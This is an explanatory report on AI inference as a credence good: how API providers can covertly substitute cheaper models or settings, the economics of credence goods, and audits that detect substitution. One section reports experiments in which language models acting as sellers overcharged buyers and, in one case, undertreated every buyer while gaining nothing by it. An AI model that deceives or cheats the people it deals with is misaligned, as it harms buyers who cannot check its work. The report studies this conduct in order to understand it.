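# AI inference as a credence good: how a buyer can know which model was served

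## What does a buyer of AI inference pay for, and what can they see?

AI inference is the running of a trained model on an input to produce an output. Companies sell it through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another over the internet. The buyer's program sends text, and the seller's servers run a model on it and return an answer with a count of the usage to be billed. A large language model, which takes in and produces text, consists of billions of numbers, called weights, that its developer set during training. The weights stay on the seller's machines, and the buyer never sees them in use.

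A buyer orders a model by name. Models differ greatly in ability and price, but several can give a plausible answer to the same question, so the buyer usually cannot tell whether an answer came from the named model, a cheaper one or a cut-down copy. Economists use the term "credence good" for a good whose quality stays hidden even after use. Car repair is the standard example, because the driver can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new gearbox.

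### One call, from request to bill

A buyer's request contains little information. The sample requests in OpenAI's programming guide *Reasoning models* contain a model name, a prompt and a setting for reasoning effort. A reasoning model generates working text before its answer, and the effort setting influences how much it generates. OpenAI's settings range from "none" to "xhigh", though some models accept only some of them.

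The server splits the prompt into tokens, short chunks of text that are often a word or part of one. It then produces the output one token at a time. At each step, it uses the model's weights and all the text so far to compute a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. It converts the scores into probabilities and draws the next token at random according to them, which is called sampling.

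The buyer receives the answer, a label with a model's name on it, and a usage record. The sample record in the OpenAI guide lists 75 input tokens and 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 were reasoning tokens. OpenAI charges for reasoning tokens as output but does not show buyers the raw reasoning, only a summary if they ask for one. The buyer in this example therefore sees at most 162 of the 1,186 output tokens on the bill. If the output reaches the buyer's length limit while the model is still reasoning, the buyer pays for the input and the reasoning but gets no visible text.

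The bill itself is simple arithmetic. OpenAI gives the formula:

charge = (input tokens × input rate + cached input tokens × cached rate + output tokens × output rate) / 1,000,000

Cached input is the part of a prompt that the server has already processed for an earlier request, and it costs much less than other input. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and the lesser GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 and $10. With nothing cached, the sample call would cost about 4.8 cents at Astra's rates, including 4.1 cents for the hidden reasoning. The same call would cost 1.2 cents at Sol's rates. A company that charged for Astra but bought Sol instead would keep the difference, about $36,000 over a million such calls.

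The label on the response would expose such a company only if the company let it, because the provider's own server fills in the label and can enter the same name whichever model it ran. The same is true of every other field. Open Responses, a specification for the format of API responses, has the provider report the settings it used (listed in Open Responses' *Reference Endpoints* (2026)), but these are also the provider's own claims. A digital signature on the response would show who made the claims, not whether they were true. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, a proposal for proving mathematically what a provider ran, dismisses signed receipts as "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect". Token counts are also self-reported, so a provider could inflate them to pad its bills.

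### Developers, hosts and resellers

Three kinds of company sell API calls, and "provider" is a handy word for whichever of them the buyer deals with.

A developer trains models and sells access to them. OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the weights of their leading models, so outsiders cannot run their own copy and compare its answers with the ones buyers receive.

A host runs models that another company trained. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, and hosts compete to serve the same models. One host, Together AI, returns a model's reasoning in a separate field, so its buyers can read the working text that OpenAI withholds. It also lists each model's context length, the amount of text the model can take into account at once.

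Resellers pass requests on to developers and hosts, and offer many companies' models through one account and one bill. OpenRouter is one such reseller. Its buyers cannot always see what they pay for, because some models, such as OpenAI's o-series, do not return their reasoning (OpenRouter, *Reasoning Tokens*). Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) call resellers "gateways" in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*. They note that a buyer cannot observe how a gateway routes a request, which model it picks, what settings it applies or how it computes the bill. They tested ten commercial gateways and found silent substitutions among them.

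### What a provider can change unseen

Substitution means serving a model or configuration other than the advertised one without telling the buyer. Swapping the whole model is only the crudest way to do it. Song's catalogue of money-saving cheats, with the reseller's tricks that Lin and colleagues describe, comes to roughly this:

- **A different model.** The provider runs a smaller or older one, or a distilled one, which is a small model trained to imitate a large one.
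- **Lower precision.** Quantization stores or computes the model's numbers with fewer bits. A model with 400 billion weights fills about 800 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 200 at four, so it needs far fewer chips, sometimes at a loss of quality.
- **Less of the model.** A network processes text in successive layers, and a provider can skip some. Many models also send each token through a few of many parallel sub-networks ("experts"), and a provider can use fewer than the design calls for.
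- **Less reasoning.** The buyer asks for high effort and the provider runs low.
- **A shortened context.** The provider drops the earlier part of a long conversation before the model processes it, or cuts the answer short.
- **A different hidden prompt.** Providers often add instructions of their own ahead of the buyer's text, and a cheaper set can replace the advertised one.
- **Unchecked drafts.** To save time, a small model can draft tokens for the large model to check. A provider can leave out the check.
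- **A cached answer.** The buyer gets a stored reply to an earlier request that was the same or merely similar.

A provider can do any of these for only some requests, such as those at busy hours. Partial substitution saves less money but is much harder to notice. Substitution means delivering something other than what was sold, whatever the motive, so quietly rerouting traffic to keep a service running still counts.

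The options depend on the seller. A developer can do everything on the list because it controls the weights, the servers and the hidden prompts. A host can too, but outsiders can obtain the true weights and run them. A reseller of a closed model cannot quantize it or skip its layers, since it never holds the weights, but it can rewrite both the buyer's requests and the model's responses. It can change the model name in the request, lower the effort setting or shorten the conversation, then restore the expected name in the response. It may also pass on a substitution unknowingly, if the host it bought from made one.

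### What only resembles substitution

Many providers send requests to a model other than the one the buyer named, and tell the buyer so. Anthropic runs safety classifiers, programs that screen requests, alongside many of its models. A buyer can ask in advance for another model to take over any request that a classifier blocks. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the response then includes the name of the model that answered, a marker where one model took over from the other, and a record of each attempt, with charges at the rates of the model that ran. In September 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek announced that from September 14 it would send all requests for its V4 Pro model to the newer V4.1 Flash, at Flash prices (DeepSeek, 2026). It soon dropped the plan, citing user demand, and kept V4 Pro on sale. Under the plan, a program that still requested V4 Pro would have received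 another model under the old name. This would have differed from covert substitution because DeepSeek announced the change publicly and would have charged the lower Flash price, while a covert substituter keeps charging the price of the model the buyer named.

But a provider may disclose that it routes queries among models without showing which model handled each one. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, an automatic router chose the underlying model for each ChatGPT query, and nobody outside the company could tell what it had done with a particular query. Users complained of erratic quality, and some suspected deliberate deception (Fortune, 2025). Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist who studies such routers, told the magazine that the router probably sent parts of one query to different models at times, but could not confirm it.

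Updates under an unchanged name are harder to judge. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, a full model ID refers to one fixed set of weights for as long as Anthropic offers it. An alias, which exists only for some older models, points to the latest dated version, so the model behind it can change without any change in the buyer's code. This is how aliases are meant to work, and a buyer who wants stability can use the full ID. Even then, the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around the weights may change, and Anthropic acknowledges that such changes occasionally alter a model's observable behaviour slightly. A buyer who notices a shift under a fixed ID therefore needs to rule out these changes before suspecting a swap.

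Ordinary serving choices can also make one model look like another. The most important is temperature, a number that sets how adventurous the sampling is. If s(i) is the score of token i and T the temperature, the server draws token i with probability

p(i) = exp(s(i)/T) / Σ exp(s(j)/T),

where the sum runs over all tokens j. A token whose score is one point above a rival's is 2.7 times as likely as the rival at a temperature of 1, and 7.4 times as likely at 0.5. At a temperature of zero, by convention, the server always takes the top token. A frequency penalty lowers the scores of tokens in proportion to how often they have already appeared. Two honest hosts with the same weights but different default settings will produce noticeably different prose, and most buyers can override the defaults. It becomes substitution only if the provider advertises or accepts one setting and runs another.

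### Search, experience and credence

Buyers can judge some qualities by inspection before they pay, such as the colour of a coat, and others only by using the product, such as the taste of tinned fish. The economist Phillip Nelson called these search and experience qualities in *Information and Consumer Behavior* (1970). In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence qualities, which normal use does not reveal. Their example was the removal of an appendix, after which the patient feels the same whether or not the organ was diseased. Later economists formally modelled how sellers behave when buyers cannot judge quality even after use.

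Darby and Karni classified qualities rather than whole goods, which suits an API call because a single call has search, experience and credence qualities. The price per token is on the provider's website, and a buyer can measure speed by timing one call. Buyers notice a large drop in quality through use, because if the provider serves a far weaker model, the code stops running and the summaries leave things out. Even after using the model, they can't observe its identity, its numerical precision, the hidden prompt or any small loss of quality that comes from changing them.

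Whether inference is closer to an experience good or a credence good depends on how well the buyer can check the answers. A programmer with a good set of automated tests will notice a decline in quality, so for them inference is close to an experience good. But people often buy inference for questions they could not answer themselves. A patient asking about a drug interaction, for example, usually cannot tell whether the answers have become worse.

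### Why one answer settles nothing

Asking a model what it is doesn't reliably identify it, because a hidden prompt can specify the name it gives. Lin and colleagues left such questions out of their tests for this reason. Correct answers to easy questions are also weak evidence, since almost any model on the market can, for example, name the capital of France.

Sending the same question twice does not help either, because sampling is random and an honest provider will often return two different texts at ordinary temperatures. The answers can differ in substance as well as wording. *The name is not the model*, a post on the forum LessWrong about one alias that led to differing systems, describes a test of 100 prompts on a system at a temperature of 1, in which 36 of the decisions flipped between runs.

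Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw but not all of the variation. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports an experiment on open-weight models with the temperature at zero, the random seed fixed and requests sent one at a time. The experiment varied only prefix caching, in which the server reuses arithmetic it has already done for the opening of a prompt. Providers commonly do this and discount the cached input, but the server still generates a new answer to each request. Repeated runs matched in every token with caching off, but with caching on, the results depended on what the server had stored. For the small model Qwen2.5-7B, the cached and uncached paths gave different results on 37 percent of 80 multi-step tasks with 16-bit weights, and on 82 percent with four-bit weights.

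The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. From left to right, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and then 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Caching changes the order of additions in a similar way, and when two candidate tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference determines which one scores higher. Every later token is then generated from different text. In the experiment, individual answers to a set of school mathematics problems changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right, with no detectable change in overall accuracy. Commercial servers add another source of variation because they process many customers' requests together, and the grouping also affects the order of additions.

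A buyer needs many answers to detect a small difference between models. Suppose the advertised model gets 90 percent of a buyer's questions right and the served model gets 88 percent. The buyer would need about 2,000 graded answers from each for the gap to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. If the provider substitutes the weaker model on only a tenth of requests, the gap shrinks to 0.2 percentage points and the buyer would need about 180,000 answers from each. The buyer also needs answers known to come from the advertised model, and for a closed model the only original source is its developer.

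## What does the theory of credence goods predict?

A buyer who cannot check what they received has to hope that the seller gains nothing by cheating. Economists have studied when that hope is reasonable, mostly with doctors and mechanics in mind, and their early models gave conflicting answers. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) traced much of the conflict to a few assumptions that earlier authors had made, often without stating them. Its single model reproduces most of the earlier results, depending on which of those assumptions hold.

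Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, note that the term covers two situations. A driver whose car has broken down does not know which repair it needs, but finds out afterwards whether the car runs. A shopper who wants dolphin-safe tuna knows what they want, but cannot tell whether they got it, even after eating it. The economic model describes the driver's situation, but an order for a named AI model has something in common with both.

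### The model and a worked example

A buyer has a problem but does not know how serious it is. It is major with probability h and minor with probability 1 − h. A seller can find out which through a diagnosis that costs the buyer d. The seller has two treatments. The cheap one costs the seller c_l and fixes only a minor problem, while the expensive one costs c_h and fixes either. The buyer gains v if the treatment works and nothing if it doesn't. For example, a car that won't start may need oil or a new engine, and a new engine will fix it in both cases.

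Sellers first post a price for each treatment, p_l and p_h. The buyer looks at the prices and either picks a seller or stays away. The seller then diagnoses the problem, supplies one of the treatments and charges one of the prices. Everyone knows h, v and the sellers' costs. Dulleck and Kerschbamer concede that assuming buyers know the costs is a very strong assumption.

The seller can cheat in three ways. Undertreatment means supplying the cheap treatment for a major problem. Overtreatment means supplying the expensive one for a minor problem. Overcharging means supplying the cheap treatment and billing for the expensive one. Only undertreatment leaves the buyer with a broken car, so the other two can go unnoticed.

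Suppose that v = 10, c_l = 2, c_h = 6 and h = 0.5, and that diagnosis is free. The surplus per buyer, meaning the value created minus the cost of creating it, depends on what the seller supplies:

- the right treatment each time: 10 − (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 6) = 6
- always the expensive treatment: 10 − 6 = 4
- always the cheap treatment: 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3

Overcharging does not change the total surplus, because it only moves money from buyer to seller. But it does harm in the long run if buyers put off repairs or stop coming because they fear being overcharged.

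Dulleck and Kerschbamer then state four assumptions:

- Homogeneity: all buyers have the same h and the same v.
- Commitment: a buyer who has received a diagnosis goes through with the treatment at the same seller.
- Liability: a seller cannot supply the cheap treatment when the buyer needs the expensive one.
- Verifiability: a seller cannot charge for the expensive treatment after supplying the cheap one, because the buyer can see and prove which one they got.

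Their main result is that homogeneity, commitment and either liability or verifiability are enough for every buyer to get the right treatment, even though no buyer ever learns what they needed. Under these conditions, sellers choose prices that remove their own motive to mistreat buyers.

### Verifiability leads to equal mark-ups

Under verifiability, the buyer can check which treatment was supplied, as a driver can by asking the mechanic for the old part. The seller can't overcharge but can still pick the wrong treatment, and will pick the one with the larger mark-up, which is the price minus the cost. The seller always supplies the expensive treatment if p_h − c_h is larger than p_l − c_l, and always supplies the cheap one if it is smaller. The seller has no reason to prefer either treatment only when the two mark-ups are equal, and the model assumes that the seller then supplies the one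 the buyer needs. In the example, equal mark-ups mean that the expensive treatment sells for 4 more than the cheap one.

A seller chooses such prices because buyers can read the seller's incentives off the price list. Take a single seller without rivals. If the prices favour the expensive treatment, buyers expect to get it every time and will pay at most 10 for it, which leaves a profit of 10 − 6 = 4. If the prices favour the cheap treatment, buyers expect it to work half the time and will pay at most 5, for a profit of 3. With equal mark-ups they expect the right treatment and will pay 10 on average, for a profit of 6. The seller therefore does best with a mark-up of

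v − d − c_l − h(c_h − c_l) = 10 − 0 − 2 − 2 = 6

on both treatments, which gives prices of 8 and 12. A buyer with a major problem pays 12 for a repair worth 10, having accepted the price list before the diagnosis.

With two or more sellers, price-cutting drives the mark-up to zero, so prices fall to 2 and 6 and buyers keep the whole surplus. Competition changes who gains from the trade, but buyers get the right treatment with one seller or several.

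Dulleck and Kerschbamer see possible signs of equal mark-ups in garages that set standard times for each job and charge one hourly rate for all of them. But the argument is delicate, because a seller with equal mark-ups earns the same whether he is honest or cheats, and the outcome depends on what sellers do when they have nothing at stake.

### Liability leads to a single price

If the buyer cannot see what the seller did but the seller is liable for solving the problem, the seller will not undertreat. It also has no reason to overtreat, since it can charge for the expensive treatment without bearing its cost. It therefore supplies the cheapest treatment that works and always bills for the more expensive one. Buyers expect this and consider only the higher price, so each seller in effect has one price for both treatments.

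A single seller charges v − d, which is 10 in the example. Competing sellers charge the average cost of the right treatment, c_l + h(c_h − c_l) = 4. This works like insurance, because buyers with minor problems pay 4 for a treatment that costs the seller 2, while buyers with major problems pay 4 for one that costs the seller 6. Dulleck and Kerschbamer compare this arrangement to American health maintenance organisations, which provide care to members for a fixed fee per person.

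If liability and verifiability both hold, the seller can cheat only by overtreating, and has no incentive to do so as long as the mark-up on the expensive treatment is no larger than on the cheap one. Many price lists meet this condition. Competing sellers could charge 2 for the cheap treatment and 6 for the expensive one, or 3 and 5, or 4 for either. Taxis come close to this case. The meter records the distance and the passenger pays on arrival, so the driver can gain only by taking a longer route than necessary. A fixed starting fee weakens the incentive to take a detour because it makes short trips relatively more profitable.

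### With neither, sellers always undertreat

When the buyer can neither see the treatment nor hold the seller responsible for the result, the seller gives everyone the cheap treatment and charges for the expensive one. Buyers know this, so they expect a value of (1 − h)v = 5. A single seller charges 5, and competing sellers charge 2. The surplus drops from 6 to 3, and half the buyers pay for a treatment that does nothing for them.

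The market can also disappear. Buyers stay away if (1 − h)v is less than c_l + d, because the cheap treatment then works too rarely to justify its cost. In the example, this happens when more than 80 percent of problems are major. At exactly 80 percent, the right treatment would still create a surplus of 4.8 per buyer, but no seller can credibly offer it. If buyers cannot tell whether the seller did anything, the seller does nothing and no price attracts a buyer.

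The example gives these results:

| Institution | Seller supplies | Prices, one seller | Prices, competing sellers | Surplus per buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | The right treatment | 8 and 12 | 2 and 6 | 6 |
| Liability | The right treatment | 10 for either | 4 for either | 6 |
| Both | The right treatment | 10 on average | 4 on average | 6 |
| Neither | Always the cheap one | 5 for either | 2 for either | 3 |

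### When buyers shop around or differ

Commitment matters most under liability alone. Buyers with minor problems overpay at the single price of 4, so a rival can offer them the cheap treatment for a little over 2 and turn everyone else away. If a second diagnosis costs less than (1 − h)(c_h − c_l), which is 2 in the example, buyers do better by trying the rival first. The sellers who charge 4 are then left with the major cases, which cost them 6 each, and have to raise their price. Sellers end up specializing in either minor or major problems. Everyone still gets the right treatment, but half the buyers pay for two diagnoses. This does not happen under verifiability, because prices already follow costs and a specialist cannot undercut them.

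When a seller has market power, differences between buyers can lead to overtreatment. Suppose that treatments are verifiable and that some buyers are more likely than others to have a major problem. A monopolist can then post two price lists. One has equal mark-ups and comes with honest advice, at a high price. The other offers the expensive treatment at a reduced price, without a serious diagnosis, and appeals to buyers who probably need it anyway. Some of these buyers get the expensive treatment when they needed only the cheaper one. Competition between sellers removes this problem.

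Dulleck and Kerschbamer acknowledge that liability and verifiability are both hard to achieve. A badly repaired car may run for weeks before it breaks down, and the breakdown may have nothing to do with the repair. A driver with a long guarantee also has less reason to look after the car. Patients who feel pain cannot prove it in court. The old part in the boot is evidence of a replacement only if the driver knows that it came from their own car and is the part on the bill.

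### What 936 people did

Dulleck and colleagues tested the theory with 936 students who played buyers and sellers for money. The experiment covered all 16 combinations of liability, verifiability, reputation and competition, with each either present or absent. In each condition, groups of four buyers and four sellers played 16 rounds. The values and costs were the same as in the worked example, and prices were whole numbers from 1 to 11.

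Anyone who did not trade in a round received 1.6 points, which changes the predictions. With neither liability nor verifiability, a trade creates a surplus of 3 points, less than the 3.2 the buyer and seller would together receive by not trading, so the market should close. When a buyer faces one seller, the predicted prices become 6 and 10 for the two treatments under verifiability, and 8 for either treatment under liability.

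In the baseline, the computer paired each buyer with a random, anonymous seller. With competition, buyers saw the prices of all four sellers and could choose among them. With reputation, they could recognise sellers they had met before, but did not learn how those sellers had treated anyone else. The next table covers only the treatments without reputation. Each cell shows the figure for buyers paired with one seller, followed by an arrow and the figure for buyers who could choose.

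| Institution | Buyers who traded | Major problems undertreated | Possible gains realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45% → 73% | 53% → 73% | 18% → 13% |
| Verifiability | 50% → 88% | 60% → 53% | 16% → 34% |
| Liability | 82% → 99% | Impossible | 84% → 92% |
| Both | 82% → 98% | Impossible | 81% → 88% |

The results under liability roughly matched the theory. Sellers overcharged in 75 percent of the cases where they could, compared with a predicted 100 percent, and the higher price was exactly 8 in more than 80 percent of trades. Buyers paid more with this protection, an average of 7.8 points per treatment compared with 7.1 with neither institution, but they were still much better off.

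Verifiability made almost no difference in the baseline, although in theory it should have worked just as well. Sellers posted equal mark-ups only about 4 percent of the time, and about 95 percent of their price lists made the cheap treatment more profitable. The most common price list was 6 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one. These prices look fair because an honest seller and the buyer would each earn 3 on average. But the seller makes 4 on the cheap treatment and only 2 on the expensive one, and many sellers provided the cheap treatment even when the buyer needed the expensive one.

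Equal mark-ups didn't ensure honesty either. Sellers who posted them overtreated in 40 percent of the cases where the problem was minor. At prices of 4 and 8, for example, the seller earns 2 from either treatment, while a buyer with a minor problem earns 6 if the seller is honest and 2 if the seller overtreats. A seller who dislikes earning less than the buyer can therefore equalize their earnings at no cost by overtreating. Dulleck and colleagues argue that people differ in how much they care about others' earnings, and that verifiability is fragile because it lets sellers act on spite without losing money. Under liability alone, overtreating costs the seller money and takes nothing from the buyer, so spiteful sellers have no reason to do it.

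Sellers' good will also explains why the market did not close when neither institution was in place. In that condition, 27 percent of sellers supplied the right treatment in all 16 rounds, and about as many always supplied the cheap one. Buyers were too trusting on average, earning 1.0 points per round when they could have earned 1.6 by staying out.

With neither institution, reputation raised trade from 45 to 63 percent and cut overcharging from 88 to 62 percent, but sellers undertreated just as often. One likely reason is that buyers notice undertreatment only when the problem was major, and in this experiment they could not warn others. Steffen Huck, Gabriele Lünser and Jean-Robert Tyran had found that reputation had a much stronger effect in a similar experiment where buyers always discovered poor quality.

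Competition lowered prices by about two points and brought in more buyers, but it did not generally reduce cheating. Verifiability seems to have helped only where buyers could choose among sellers. With competition alone, players realised 34 percent of the possible gains when treatments were verifiable and 13 percent when they were not. With reputation added, the figures were 46 and 14 percent. Liability by itself achieved far more than 46 percent.

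The 2006 article opened by advising buyers to ask for the old part. The 2011 paper withdraws that advice and recommends legal liability instead. This recommendation needs some caution because the software in the experiment did not let liable sellers undertreat, whereas a court must first establish what the buyer needed and whether the seller's work caused the failure.

### Fraud in real markets

*Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) reviews field studies of fraud, many of which used undercover customers. Gottschalk and colleagues sent one patient with healthy teeth to 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 of them recommended treatment. Dentists recommended it more often when the patient appeared to be of low social status. Schneider took a car to garages and found that more than half of the repairs were unnecessary. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter found that when Austrian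 computer repair shops learned that an insurer would pay, they mostly inflated the working hours on the bill, and some replaced parts that worked.

Financial advice shows the same pattern. Anagol and colleagues sent people to ask for life insurance in India, where agents earn commissions that differ by product. As few as 5 percent of the agents' recommendations were suitable.

The taxi study by Balafoutas and colleagues comes closest to a test of the theory. About 45 percent of drivers took at least a short detour, while 11 percent overcharged for the distance driven. Detours are overtreatment, the only form of cheating possible in the model when the meter works and the passenger pays on arrival. Some drivers overcharged by tampering with the meter or inventing surcharges.

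Real sellers seem to overtreat far more than the students did. Part of the gap comes from how researchers look for fraud, since sending a patient with healthy teeth can reveal only overtreatment. Dulleck and colleagues give other reasons from medicine. Doctors often do not set their own prices, and the official fee may leave a larger margin on the bigger procedure. Diagnosis is uncertain, so a doctor who fears a lawsuit does more to be safe. Insured patients have little reason to object. Field studies like these show that cheating is common and responds to financial incentives, but most vary no more than one factor, so researchers can't use them to rank the institutions as they can with the experiment.

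### Language models as buyers and sellers

Two recent papers repeat the experiment with a language model as the mechanic, the expert who sets prices, diagnoses the problem and chooses the treatment. In some versions, a model also plays the driver. Neither paper covers companies that host models or doubts about which model is running.

In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. Four sellers competed for four buyers in a single round, with the same costs and values as before. When Claude played every role, all the buyers approached a seller if liability applied, and none did otherwise. Claude sellers usually cheated when Erlei told them to maximise their own earnings or gave them no goal. When told to maximise the combined earnings of buyer and seller, they supplied the right treatment but still overcharged under liability,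 which does not change the combined earnings.

Without liability or verifiability, human buyers were warier of the model than of other people. Sixty-six percent approached a human seller, but only 44 to 50 percent approached a Claude seller whose goal was its own profit. With liability, the gap disappeared, and 77 or 78 percent approached each kind of seller.

The theory failed most clearly under verifiability. It assumes that a seller with nothing to gain from cheating will be honest. Erlei gave some Claude sellers a record of 300 choices by human buyers, and these sellers responded by charging 4 and 8, which are equal mark-ups. Human buyers approached them about as readily as they approached human sellers. The Claude sellers then undertreated every buyer with a major problem, although they gained nothing by it.

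*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) reports simulations in which OpenAI's GPT-5.1 played both buyers and sellers. The buyers responded to price levels and ignored mark-ups. In single-round markets with verifiability, every buyer approached sellers who charged about 4 and 7, prices that make undertreatment profitable. None approached sellers who charged about 5 and 9, prices that should have signalled honesty, although both groups of sellers intended to cheat.

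Over 16 rounds, prices fell and nearly all the buyers entered the market, but sellers not told to care about buyers kept undertreating them. Reputation had no consistent effect. It reduced the group's total earnings from about 15 points per round to 10, out of a possible 24, when sellers were told to maximise their own profit, but raised them from about 15 to 20 when sellers had no stated goal. Verifiability did not reliably help either, and it lowered total earnings when sellers had no stated goal. The sellers' instructions mattered most. Sellers told to maximise combined earnings rarely cheated, but charged so little that they lost money.

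Erlei's earlier paper suggests a way to use this. He let human sellers hand their decisions to Claude and choose its goal from a list. With no liability or verifiability, markets reached 74 percent of their maximum income when buyers could see the chosen goal, and 52 percent when they could not. These percentages include what people earn by staying out of the market, so they are higher than the 2011 figures. Buyers who could see the goals shifted from self-interested sellers to those whose model maximised combined earnings. This worked because the experimenter guaranteed that the model used the displayed goal, whereas an ordinary seller could display one instruction and run another.

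## How does API access fit the theory, and when does substitution pay?

In the theory, the seller decides which treatment the buyer needs and then which one to supply. A buyer of inference can make the first decision by naming a model, or leave both to the provider by using an automatic router. How the provider can cheat depends on who makes the first decision.

### Buyers who name a model

A buyer who orders GPT-6.2 Astra has already decided what they need, like a shopper looking for dolphin-safe tuna. If the provider runs a cheaper model and bills for Astra, the theory classes this as overcharging. If the cheaper model fails at the task, it is also undertreatment.

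*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) treats this as moral hazard, the economists' term for skimping on something the other party cannot observe. It proposes paying providers by measured performance. But measurements are noisy, so a provider may pay for the expensive model and still score badly, which weakens its reason to use that model.

Verifiability should work much better for named models than it did in the experiment by Dulleck and colleagues. It had little effect there because sellers still chose the treatment, and many chose the wrong one. When a buyer orders a named model, the provider doesn't have that choice. If the buyer could see which model ran, they would know whether the provider had filled the order, regardless of its mark-ups.

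The buyer's own diagnosis can still be wrong. Sarantinos (2026) proposes a commodity market in inference in *The Graded Kilobyte*, and complains that companies send even trivial summaries to the most expensive models because they cannot certify the quality of cheaper ones. Sarantinos attributes this to the theory of credence goods, in which "buyers rationally default to the expensive option". That overstates Dulleck and Kerschbamer's result, since sellers in their model supply the cheap treatment when neither liability nor verifiability holds. Companies may well overbuy, but Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model does not cover buyers who never ask an expert.

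### Buyers who use a router

A buyer who uses a router lets the provider diagnose which model each request needs, so the provider can undertreat and overtreat as well as overcharge. If the provider charges each model's own rate, it gains by choosing the model with the larger mark-up. Equal mark-ups would remove this bias, but buyers can recognise them only if they know what each model costs to run, which they rarely do for closed models.

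If the provider charges a flat subscription fee, each use of the larger model only adds to its costs. Sellers also charge a single price under liability, but here nobody holds the provider liable for a failed answer, so the theory predicts that everyone will get the cheap treatment, the smaller model. Unhappy subscribers can leave, however, and Mahmood (2026), in *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs*, worked out how far that threat protects them.

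In Mahmood's game, a provider has a standard model and a slower, more expensive reasoning model. One attempt with a model costs the provider c, makes the user wait for a time t and succeeds with probability p. After a failure, the user either tries again or gives up, and each user who gives up costs the provider P in expected future revenue.

Suppose the standard model costs the provider 1 cent per attempt, takes 10 seconds and succeeds half the time, while the reasoning model costs 6 cents, takes 15 seconds and succeeds 90 percent of the time. If users retry until they succeed, the provider's average cost per solved task is the cost per attempt divided by the success rate, which is 2 cents with the standard model and 6.7 cents with the reasoning model. The provider therefore prefers the standard model. Users would be better off with the reasoning model, because their average wait, calculated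 the same way, is 16.7 seconds instead of 20.

If users give up after one failure, the provider's expected cost per task is c + (1 − p)P. The standard model is then cheaper for the provider whenever P is below (6 − 1)/(0.9 − 0.5) = 12.5 cents. When losing users costs very little, Mahmood finds that a provider may slow its models down to discourage use.

These conflicts arise even though the users in the game know the routing policy. Real users usually know less, which makes it easier for the provider to act against their interests. But the game has only one provider, and a rival would make it easier for users to leave.

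A mechanic can inspect a car before repairing it, but as Sarantinos points out, nobody can observe how difficult a prompt is until a model has tried to answer it. Even an honest router therefore has to guess and will sometimes pick a model that is too weak. The buyer cannot tell such a mistake from deliberate undertreatment.

Some buyers choose the model but let a reseller choose the host. According to OpenRouter's page for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the reseller moves to the next-best host when one returns an error. Hosts may run the same model at different precision, so the buyer can get a different configuration after the switch.

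### Can buyers learn quality by experience?

A company that makes a million calls a month can measure the average quality of the answers and drop a provider that gets worse. If all buyers could do this, inference would be an experience good, and competition alone might keep providers honest. Even Sarantinos calls inference "not entirely" a credence good, because some tricks leave visible traces in the text.

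The objection holds for checkable tasks at high volume. Suppose the advertised model passes 90 percent of a company's automated code tests and the substitute passes 70 percent. The gap reaches twice its standard error after about 30 graded answers from each model. A company that runs thousands of tests a day would notice almost immediately.

Rare errors are much harder to measure. If the advertised model makes a serious mistake in one answer in 1,000 and the substitute in two, the buyer needs about 12,000 graded answers from each to tell them apart. A small firm making 500 calls a month would take two years to collect that many from one provider, and would have to recognise every mistake.

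Open-ended work often has no answer key. Zhang, Li and Bao (2026) argue in *AI as a Credence Good* that AI services are not pure experience goods, because buyers may miss an invented citation or a program that fails only in unusual cases, or may discover the mistake only after acting on it. The paper cites an experiment by Biermann and colleagues (2022) in which people still perceived algorithmic advice as a credence good after using it repeatedly.

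A buyer who measures average quality learns how good the service is, but not which model it runs. If the provider has substituted from the first day, the buyer sees no drop in quality. A buyer who only wants good results for the money may not mind, since they can compare providers and choose the best. But a scientist who publishes findings about GPT-5 needs the answers to come from GPT-5.

Even a buyer who can judge every answer depends on rival providers for good service. *Pay for The Second-Best Service* (2025) models a buyer who scores each answer and divides a long series of queries among providers, any of which may secretly switch models. It proves that if providers have a reliably near-optimal strategy under a buying rule, that rule cannot guarantee the buyer much more than the second-best provider would give if it were honest. The best provider can lower its quality until it is barely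 ahead of the runner-up, and the buyer still has no better option.

### The condition for cheating

Suppose a provider handles Q requests, substitutes a cheaper model on a fraction r of them and saves s each time. Let d be the chance that someone detects this, and L what the provider then loses in penalties and future business. Substitution pays if

r × s × Q > d × L.

To deter substitution, the provider's loss if caught must be at least r × s × Q / d. The chance of detection, d, rises with the substitution rate, r, because an audit is more likely to catch a provider that substitutes more often.

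*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) measured this for an audit that compares 200 answers with what a trusted copy of the advertised model would probably write. In one test, the advertised model was Gemma-4-31B-it, an open-weight model, and the substitute was a model from the same family that uses only part of its network for each token. With short replies, the audit detected substitution 29 percent of the time at r = 5 percent, 89 percent at r = 10 percent and 100 percent, to the nearest percent, at r = 25 percent.

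The table applies these figures to a million requests, assuming a saving of 0.2 cents each and an audit that always detects full substitution. The last column shows the provider's expected gain if detection would cost it $1,000.

| Requests substituted | Saving | Chance of detection | Loss needed to deter | Expected gain if L = $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $100 | 0.29 | $345 | −$190 |
| 10% | $200 | 0.89 | $225 | −$690 |
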